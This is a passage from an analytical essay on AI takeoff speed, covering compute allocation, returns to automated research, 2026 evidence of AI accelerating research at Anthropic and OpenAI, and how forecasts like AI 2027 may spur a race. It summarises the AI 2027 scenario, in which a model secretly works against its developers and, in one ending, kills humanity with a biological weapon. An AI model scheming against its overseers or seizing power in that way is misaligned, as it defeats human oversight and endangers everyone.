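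Slowing down once capability reaches a trigger level can be more useful than slowing down from the start. The table uses the same equation to compare a tenfold cut in capability research's share of compute for the whole takeoff with the same cut starting when capability reaches 0.5.

| Share of compute used for capability research | First half of the climb (months) | Second half of the climb (months) |
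|---|---|---|
| 50 percent throughout | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 percent throughout | 29.2 | 4.0 |
| 50 percent, then 5 percent from halfway | 15.1 | 7.9 |

The later cut delays the finish by only five months, but it gives the company nearly twice as long with the most capable systems as the permanent cut does. This is because a company that slows from the start has many more chips by the time it reaches the second half. The calculation covers one company and leaves out what its rivals do.

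The Framework doesn't require a cut like this. When a model reaches a critical level for AI research, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. It can keep developing the model without making that judgment, as long as the model is adequately secured against theft. Even then, it can accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, other companies protect similar models to the same level. In a race, that exception could let the least careful developer set the standard. The rule on internal use could still slow research considerably if Google DeepMind classed AI research as a high-risk use, because the company would then need to show that its precautions worked before using its best model to build the next one.

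### Whether Google counts its own effect on the pace

The 2025 plan treats investment in AI mainly as a trend to forecast. Shah and colleagues argue that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, because there will probably be enough power, chips and data, and because the money to be made by automating work gives developers a strong reason to invest. Google is one of the biggest spenders, but the plan doesn't address how much slower progress would be if Google spent less.

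Shah and colleagues want to use AI tools throughout their research so that safety work can keep up as AI progress accelerates. They say many of these tools also help capability research, so this part of the plan contributes to the acceleration it is meant to address. Using the tools may still be the right choice, especially if rivals have similar ones.

Shah and colleagues say that competition could lead companies to neglect safety, and that governance is at least as important as the technical work. They leave both out of the plan because one company can't settle them, and note that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. That is a fair reason not to promise a unilateral slowdown, but it doesn't justify leaving out the effect of Google's own choices, which the company knows better than anyone outside it. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that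 show how progress would change under different decisions about investment and strategy. For DeepMind, this could mean estimating how many weeks would separate two critical levels if Google halved the compute it spent on capability research.

Later documents partly measure the company's effect. One critical level in the April 2026 Framework applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Another applies when a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. To judge whether a model is near these levels, Google DeepMind may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

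Google's own speedup therefore now counts as a warning sign. The Framework still doesn't treat the pace as Google's choice. It also still relies in practice on gradual progress, because an alert threshold gives no warning if a model can jump from below it to past the critical level between two assessments.

Google DeepMind's rules may also change too slowly for the takeoff they are meant to cover. The company promises to review the Framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has good reason to think the rules are no longer adequate. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. So far DeepMind has moved faster than it promised. *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. Even with a new version every seven months, an 18-month takeoff would have room for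 only two, and nearly 60 percent of the climb would come after the second.

DeepMind could revise the rules sooner if its tests showed rapid acceleration, but the decision would be largely its own. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update's new category of lower-level warnings but criticised the company for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

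## The automation of AI research at the leading companies

Shah and colleagues counted research done by AI as an input to progress, alongside chips and data. By 2026 the leading companies were using a lot of it. In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 working days for every day its human researchers worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents had done less work in total than the researchers. This input can grow much faster than a company can hire researchers, because better agents speed up the research that produces their successors.

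### The feedback loop and the returns to research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge a company's workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. An *intelligence explosion* would follow if the loop produced years of progress in months. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build.

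If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, OpenAI has enough computers to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. Its computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. The estimate divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used on average for research tasks that would take a person up to one working day.

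To see whether the loop speeds up, Chan and colleagues use essentially the same equation as Shah and colleagues, in which λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software quality, *A*, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. If effort is *kA*, the growth rate of software quality is:

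$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The *returns parameter*, *r* = λ/β, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort when progress is steady. If *r* is 1, each doubling of software adds just enough researchers to produce the next doubling in the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer, even though AI is doing all the work.

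The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software used in training. The last column uses the averages that Chan and colleagues adopt, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The first column uses the value of *r* for computer chess that Shah and colleagues cite, with the same β.

| Doubling of software quality | *r* = 0.83 (months) | *r* = 1 (months) | *r* = 1.39 (months) |
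|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Ninth | 11.7 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine | 68 | 41 | 17 |

In the last column, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. In the first column, the same nine doublings take more than five years, and the pace falls to about a third of its starting rate. If *r* stayed at 1.39, software would become infinitely good after 19 months. That can't happen, so *r* must eventually drop below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

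The best evidence on *r* suggests acceleration but is not conclusive. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates may also be too high, because compute grew quickly during the years they cover and some software improvements only help on bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise *r*.

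### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

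METR mainly measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

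*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But other ways of analysing the data gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', or its earlier scores may have been too low.

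A doubling of the pace also doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason step by step. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably also contributed to the speedup in late 2025. The claim about AI therefore depends on METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, and Anthropic redacted those reasons.

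Outsiders were seeing less acceleration. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Part of the difference may be that companies have better models than they release. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the speedup estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

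Small differences around a twofold speedup matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company reaches this threshold, called "dramatically accelerated progress", when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

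Other evidence measures what workers do or how productive they feel. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though available compute had also grown.

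People's own estimates of their productivity are harder to trust. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. By February 2026, the experiment was probably underestimating the speedup from AI, because 30 to 50 percent of developers were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without it (METR 2026).

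A later survey by METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

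Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project combined several of these sources. His median estimate in 2026 was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. He treated a gain of 4 percent, the low end of METR's experimental results, as roughly a lower bound. He also estimated that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, so engineers who start out twice as fast would be three times as fast after five months and five times as fast after ten.

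### Why more code is not the same as faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, works out what this implies about research. Suppose research output depends on code, *q*ₙ, and everything else a researcher does, *q*ₒ, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues:

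$$Y = q_n^{\,\beta}\,q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which is different from the β in the feedback loop. If that share was one half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code multiplies research per person by √8, or about 2.8.

The eightfold figure is probably too high, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task. If that also holds at Anthropic, the real increase in code is closer to 4.4-fold. AI also helps less with high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated increase in each researcher's output to about twofold. People also write things they would never have bothered with before, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

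Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which the pace of research and development is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With no extra compute, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast raise the pace by a factor of only about 1.8, so the eightfold increase in code less than doubles the pace of research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much faster researchers must work. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months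 the figure may be nearer ten.

Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about five and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic had estimated it would need roughly ten times the increase in productivity it was observing.

| Estimate | How much faster researchers must work to double the pace |
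|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | 8 times |
| Cotra | about 10 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times |

If Anthropic's employees really were four times as productive in the spring, the first row implies that progress had already doubled, and the last implies that it had barely changed. METR's later estimate makes the last row hard to believe, because under that row researchers would have to be working nearly forty times as fast for AI to account for most of a doubling.

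### What could limit the speed whatever companies decide

Compute for experiments is the most serious potential bottleneck. Researchers find better algorithms by testing them, and small tests may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that software research alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they help experiments and training runs equally.

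It is unknown whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and a large AI workforce might get better at it. Kwa also notes that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, this raises total research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year, even if researchers get no faster.

Another limit is work that AI can't do well. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents did in August. But the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code suggests that researchers can make some use of extra code without a matching increase in planning, judgment and other work, unless much of the new code is worthless. If they couldn't, then with half of research time going to work that AI doesn't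 speed up, the amount of code worth writing could at most double, however fast AI wrote it.

Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, and three co-authors have modelled the same problem for both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, an explosion is possible in principle if automation advances fast enough in both, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. There is little data on which tasks those will be.

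Training also takes time, and a leading model can need three months or more. By the third doubling in the fast column of the table, software quality doubles in 2.6 months. From then on, the loop could continue at that speed only if companies learned to train models faster or improved existing ones without retraining them from scratch. When the AI Futures Project added explicit training runs to its model of takeoff, takeoff became somewhat slower.

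Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones work, and much AI research has the same quick feedback. Research in biology often lacks that feedback, so AI might improve quickly at AI research while advancing more slowly elsewhere.

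Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding is more relevant than general arguments about limits because METR could look at the company's data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

Besides these limits, the actual pace depends on how many chips a company gives its AI researchers, because that affects *k* in the equation for the loop. Halving *k* doesn't change *r*, but it makes every doubling take 2^λ times as long. With λ = 1.40, the nine doublings in the fast column would take about 45 months instead of 17. This probably overstates the effect, because λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, and in practice they would duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were one half, like the elasticity in Gan's equation, halving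 *k* would make each doubling take 1.4 times as long.

### What companies decide and how rivals affect those decisions

OpenAI says it met its target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In setting this target, the company has chosen to strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, though it says nobody yet knows how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself.

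How much this decision matters to competitors depends on *r*. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another on the same path, and neither learns anything from the other. With *r* at 1.39, the leader's software starts about 1.6 times as good as its rival's and is 14 times as good by the time the leader completes nine doublings. With *r* at 0.83, the advantage shrinks from 1.6 times to 1.2 times. A company that believes *r* is above 1 therefore has much more reason to fear falling behind, even if that belief is wrong.

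The fear of falling behind a rival affects how a company divides its compute. If the rival moves chips from serving customers to research, the company has more reason to do the same, and safety work has to compete for the compute that is left.

Restricting one model may do little to reduce the total compute a company uses for research. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its newest class of model, after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra fell by 59 percent over the following week. Compute for other models rose by 17 percent from a larger base, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Research on older models may be less useful, so the restriction could still have slowed progress. But a company that wants to slow research overall also has to decide how to use the chips that such a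 restriction frees up.

Companies also decide whether to use their newest model for research before releasing it. Waiting would give outsiders time to test the model before it helped build its successor. In Gan's equation, having the Automated Coder do all the research lengthens takeoff from 18 to 30 months, so the choice of model can greatly affect the speed of takeoff. A company that waits alone therefore gives up much of its speed while its rivals keep theirs. A company can also keep a model private and still use it, so customers won't necessarily find the problems first. Some of the August 2026 proposals for American regulation would limit which models may do research.

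Human review is the third thing companies control. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions may catch mistakes, but they take time, and the same delay holds up more research as AI gets faster. If research waits a month while people check each new generation of software, this adds nine months to the 17-month total in the table's fast column. The first doubling takes 5.5 months instead of 4.5, while the ninth takes three times as long, 1.5 months instead of half a month.

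A company under pressure from a rival might shorten its reviews or leave them to AI. This could happen without anyone ordering it. Kwa suggests that if AI makes coding fast enough, researchers will no longer have time to read the code. Chan and colleagues worry that people who participate less in research will also lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. If they do, restoring the reviews later would be harder than keeping them.

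### What companies should measure and disclose

IFP recommends that companies publish much more about these choices, including data on how well internal models do at AI research, which tasks companies give them, and how often people review or intervene in each kind of task. It also recommends that companies show how they divide compute among training, other research and customers, and compare the models they use internally with those they release. It suggests separating how much data, algorithms and different kinds of training each contribute to progress, which would help outsiders estimate how much of an acceleration comes from AI.

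IFP would leave all of this voluntary. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose only how they manage risks, what incidents they have, and how they intend their models to behave. One bill it discusses, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff could work inside the companies.

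IFP's proposal on speed is to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and researchers to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Progress might still be much faster than today. The proposal directly addresses the problem of where spare chips go, but somebody would have to know how the company uses its compute.

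Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to provide that reliably. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access and then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The concern is reasonable, because publishing a successful research method could speed up every developer. IFP thinks most such information is less sensitive than companies fear, since their competitors already know the general technical facts.

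Confidential reporting would avoid much of this conflict, because competitors wouldn't see the figures. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, say policymakers should consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would include how each company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers, which is the information needed for better estimates of *r*. A government could then compare companies without relying on each one's own account of how much AI had sped up its research.

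## Situational Awareness and AI 2027 as forecasts that may speed up the race

Beliefs about how fast takeoff will go can change how fast it goes. A company that expects progress to keep accelerating, whether from its own data or someone else's forecast, has more reason to hurry. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if people's reactions help make it come true, and *self-defeating* if they help prevent what it describes.

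Two of the best-known forecasts of AI progress may speed up the race they describe. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he argued that takeoff would be fast and that the United States had to reach it before China. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of such a race with two possible endings, including one in which everyone dies.

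### What the two forecasts said about speed and China

Aschenbrenner's takeoff starts at AGI, when AI can do the work of an expert AI researcher. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculates that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. Better algorithms already make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year. He thinks automated researchers could probably fit ten years of this progress into one, and that superintelligence could follow AGI in less than a year.

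Aschenbrenner estimates that a million times as many researchers would speed up progress only tenfold, because they would still need compute for experiments. The tenfold figure depends on his judgment of how much better automated researchers would be at choosing and checking experiments. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he expects would delay the speedup by a couple of years, to about 2028.

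Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying is military. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was in the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. If takeoff is fast, he thinks a few months might be enough. He expects China to compete by stealing American algorithms and building faster. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

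Aschenbrenner thought the most dangerous situation was a close race, in which neither side would have room for caution. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months in the middle of takeoff or move much of its compute to safety research, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly do neither. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He wanted America to get far ahead, use part of the lead to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it was clear who would win.

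In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI that can do all its coding by March 2027, which is close to the Automated Coder milestone. By December its AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project described progress over that year as roughly its median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By August China's leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain and has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent.

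AI 2027 splits into two endings in October. Researchers have found signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, and the government gives its successors a large role in the military and in policy. Once there are enough robots to replace people, the AI releases a biological weapon and kills everyone.

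In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 off and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. This model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. OpenBrain loses its lead by December. It regains the lead because the President has forced its American competitors to sell it most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total to 50 percent. Talks with China produce nothing. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

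Takeoff therefore lasts about eleven months in the slowdown ending and at most nine in the race ending. The vote changes the speed very little, and it saves humanity only because safety researchers manage to solve their main problems in a few months.

### How a forecast of fast takeoff could help cause one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and could help start a real race. A forecast of fast takeoff is a particularly persuasive form of such talk because it gives readers a reason to think that coming second is as bad as losing.

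A forecast can work this way only if it changes the mind of somebody who controls money or compute. By the time *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so they hardly needed convincing that it was close. Officials had more to learn, but they may be harder to convince. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

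Readers who believe the forecast must also decide that hurrying is safer than holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses an example to show how easily this decision can change. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If they also think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, and consider that outcome equally bad, they will build it.

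The same leaders would hold back if they put China's chance at 5 percent. A forecast that raises their estimate from 5 to 20 percent can start an American race, even though nothing about China or the technology has changed. It can also stop a race if it raises the estimated risk of losing control from 10 to 30 percent. Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both describe a dangerous rival and a dangerous technology, so their effect on a reader depends on which danger the reader finds more convincing.

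Hurrying must then speed up takeoff. In Gan's progress equation, companies would need about seven times as much research compute throughout takeoff to shorten it from 18 months to the nine in *AI 2027*. Moving almost all their chips from customers to research would not quite double their research compute. The rest would require nearly a year's extra growth in compute, with compute doubling every six months. A frightened government could pay for some of that, but spending alone is unlikely to turn a moderately fast takeoff into the one in *AI 2027*.

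A company that skips safety checks by no longer waiting for people to review each new generation of software could save months without buying more chips. This is the most plausible way for fear of a rival to shorten takeoff a lot, and also the most dangerous.

Finally, the rivals have to respond by hurrying too. American companies are the most likely to do so, because they are close together and watch one another constantly, but China may not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and trying to win on uses such as robots and drones. That strategy would make little sense for a government that believed in a fast takeoff. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China didn't appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

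A rival can also respond in ways that slow AI progress. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks cut the speed of China's progress by 40 percent. Real governments might sabotage or bomb each other's data centres. These attacks would make the race more dangerous, but takeoff could take longer.

### When a small lead would be decisive

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people usually talk about an AI race without noticing what the idea of a race assumes. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but nobody won electricity or cars in a way that permanently changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander expected AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where the country that is behind has a slightly worse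 version and can steal or copy the better one.

In his view, a small lead is decisive only in a very fast takeoff, where AI passes some threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a six-month gap becomes enormous. This creates a problem for people who want to race but aren't worried about losing control. A delay won't be a disaster if AI is an ordinary technology, and a takeoff fast enough to make a delay disastrous would leave no time to fix the problems in one model before a much stronger one replaces it.

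Alexander is right about the connection, but it doesn't require a sharp threshold. On the smooth 18-month path that Gan describes, a rival exactly two months behind the leader would trail by 0.03 on the capability index after two months and by 0.40 when the leader finishes. The same two-month lead becomes a much larger lead in capability because progress is much faster at the end.

Even so, the rival would finish two months later, so the leader would have only that long to turn its advantage into real power. Factories and armies take time to build, but Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might succeed without them, for example by hacking an enemy's military. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he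 is right, a two-month lead wouldn't be decisive even at the end of a fast takeoff.

Katzke and Futerman use the same condition to argue against racing. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up, or see the danger coming and step in. Only an extremely rapid jump would give one state a decisive military advantage. But such a jump would also make racing extremely dangerous, because it would leave the least time to develop methods of control and give rivals a reason to attack before the project is finished, unless they could steal the results, in which case there would be no lead. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer to hold back together, and would race only if they expected others to.

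Aschenbrenner accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion about treaties. He argues that if a few months can decide everything, each side will be too tempted to cheat. They disagree about whether a country could detect cheating in time. Katzke and Futerman think it could, partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That distinction is hard to believe in now that companies use the same data centres, and often the same models, to serve customers and to do AI research. Inspectors would need to know both where the computers were and what they were doing.

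### What readers did

In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it were getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The same fear drives the scenario's race ending, but Vance probably didn't get it from *AI 2027*, because many people in Washington were worried about China before it came out.

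The most striking case of possible influence is a November 2024 recommendation by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would end up running its own AGI project. The timing is consistent with influence but is weak evidence for it, because Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published essays that year urging democracies to stay ahead in AI. The commissioners could have taken the idea from them or thought of it themselves.

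The recommendation also had little immediate effect. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman found that the case for racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy. Nine months later, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) still reported that experts disagreed about how likely a single government project was.

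Race rhetoric had become louder by 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both statements resemble *Situational Awareness*, but Trump wants to beat China and Zuckerberg competes with Chinese companies, so each had reason to say these things whether or not he had read it.

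Aschenbrenner founded a fund, also called Situational Awareness, that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. His investors presumably took his forecast seriously, but the sum is about 0.2 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. Buying existing shares also doesn't directly pay for new chips.

The chip boom and the rivalry with China also started too early for either work to have caused them. The boom was under way in 2023, and the United States was already restricting chip exports to China when Aschenbrenner wrote Situational Awareness, which praises the restrictions. The forecasts may have made people more willing to continue, but none of this evidence shows a government or company speeding up because of them.

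Some readers worried that the forecasts would push China to race harder. Hanania raised that possibility in the title of *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. The early reaction to *AI 2027* gives the worry little support. In the first few days, many Chinese-language reports focused on the technical predictions and left out DeepCent and the race with America, though Chinese officials could have read the original.

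### The missile gap

The United States has raced in response to a mistaken forecast before. In the late 1950s, officials and journalists predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, fewer than the Americans, but the United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

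The comparison with the missile gap is useful because an alarming forecast about a rival can encourage a buildup that continues after the forecast proves wrong. But the cases differ in two ways. Kennedy claimed that America was falling behind, while Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both put America ahead. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviets had, but AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could therefore last longer.

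A forecast of fast takeoff can become more accurate as people act on it, because better AI helps build the next AI. This is its most important difference from the missile gap forecast, which became less accurate with each new American missile.

### The authors' replies and the warning that defeats itself

The AI Futures Project wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was predictive accuracy. It said it preferred the slowdown choice to the race choice, and listed cutting corners on safety among the consequences of an international race. These statements answer the charge that it was promoting a race, but the scenario could still help cause one if readers remember DeepCent's two-month lag and forget how the race ends.

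Critics of Aschenbrenner's essays made a stronger accusation in *Linkpost*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought that even his solutions led towards catastrophe. The commenter expected him to reply that "this is just realism", but didn't believe it. Another summarised his plan as racing at breakneck speed and then hoping to make the result safe, and worried that officials would first encounter these ideas in that form.

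That summary leaves out the purpose of Aschenbrenner's large lead, which was to give America time to slow down. But the plan has a weakness, as the critics have noticed. America would have to hurry to build that lead, and China would see the hurry long before it saw any restraint.

Aschenbrenner's essays contain a better defence than realism. He expected AI's own success to make China take it seriously, as revenue grew rapidly and companies built trillion-dollar data centres. If he was right, his warning could only make China react sooner. That might still matter, because China would have more time to build power stations and chip factories, but it is a much smaller effect than starting a race that would otherwise never have happened.

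A frightening forecast can also slow takeoff if it persuades people to prevent what it describes. In *AI 2027*, for example, the leaked memo and the public anger that follows lead to the 6–4 vote. In reality, people with the power to slow AI down must believe the warning, and they must either expect their rivals to slow down too or be far enough ahead to slow down anyway. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that it is harder to convince them that rivals will slow down than to convince them of the danger.

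The AI Futures Project has since tried to address that problem. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo described the plan as a proposal, not a prediction. It would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development.

Checking whether the forecasts came true won't be enough to tell which effect was larger. The forecasters will look right if takeoff is fast, even if they helped cause it, and wrong if their warning works. Separate forecasts for a world that races and a world that slows down would help. *AI 2027* comes close with its two endings, but they share the same story until October 2027, when OpenBrain already has an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Neither the AI Futures Project nor Aschenbrenner estimated how much publishing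 a forecast would change the speed of takeoff.

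## The AI Futures Project's forecasts and what they assume about policy

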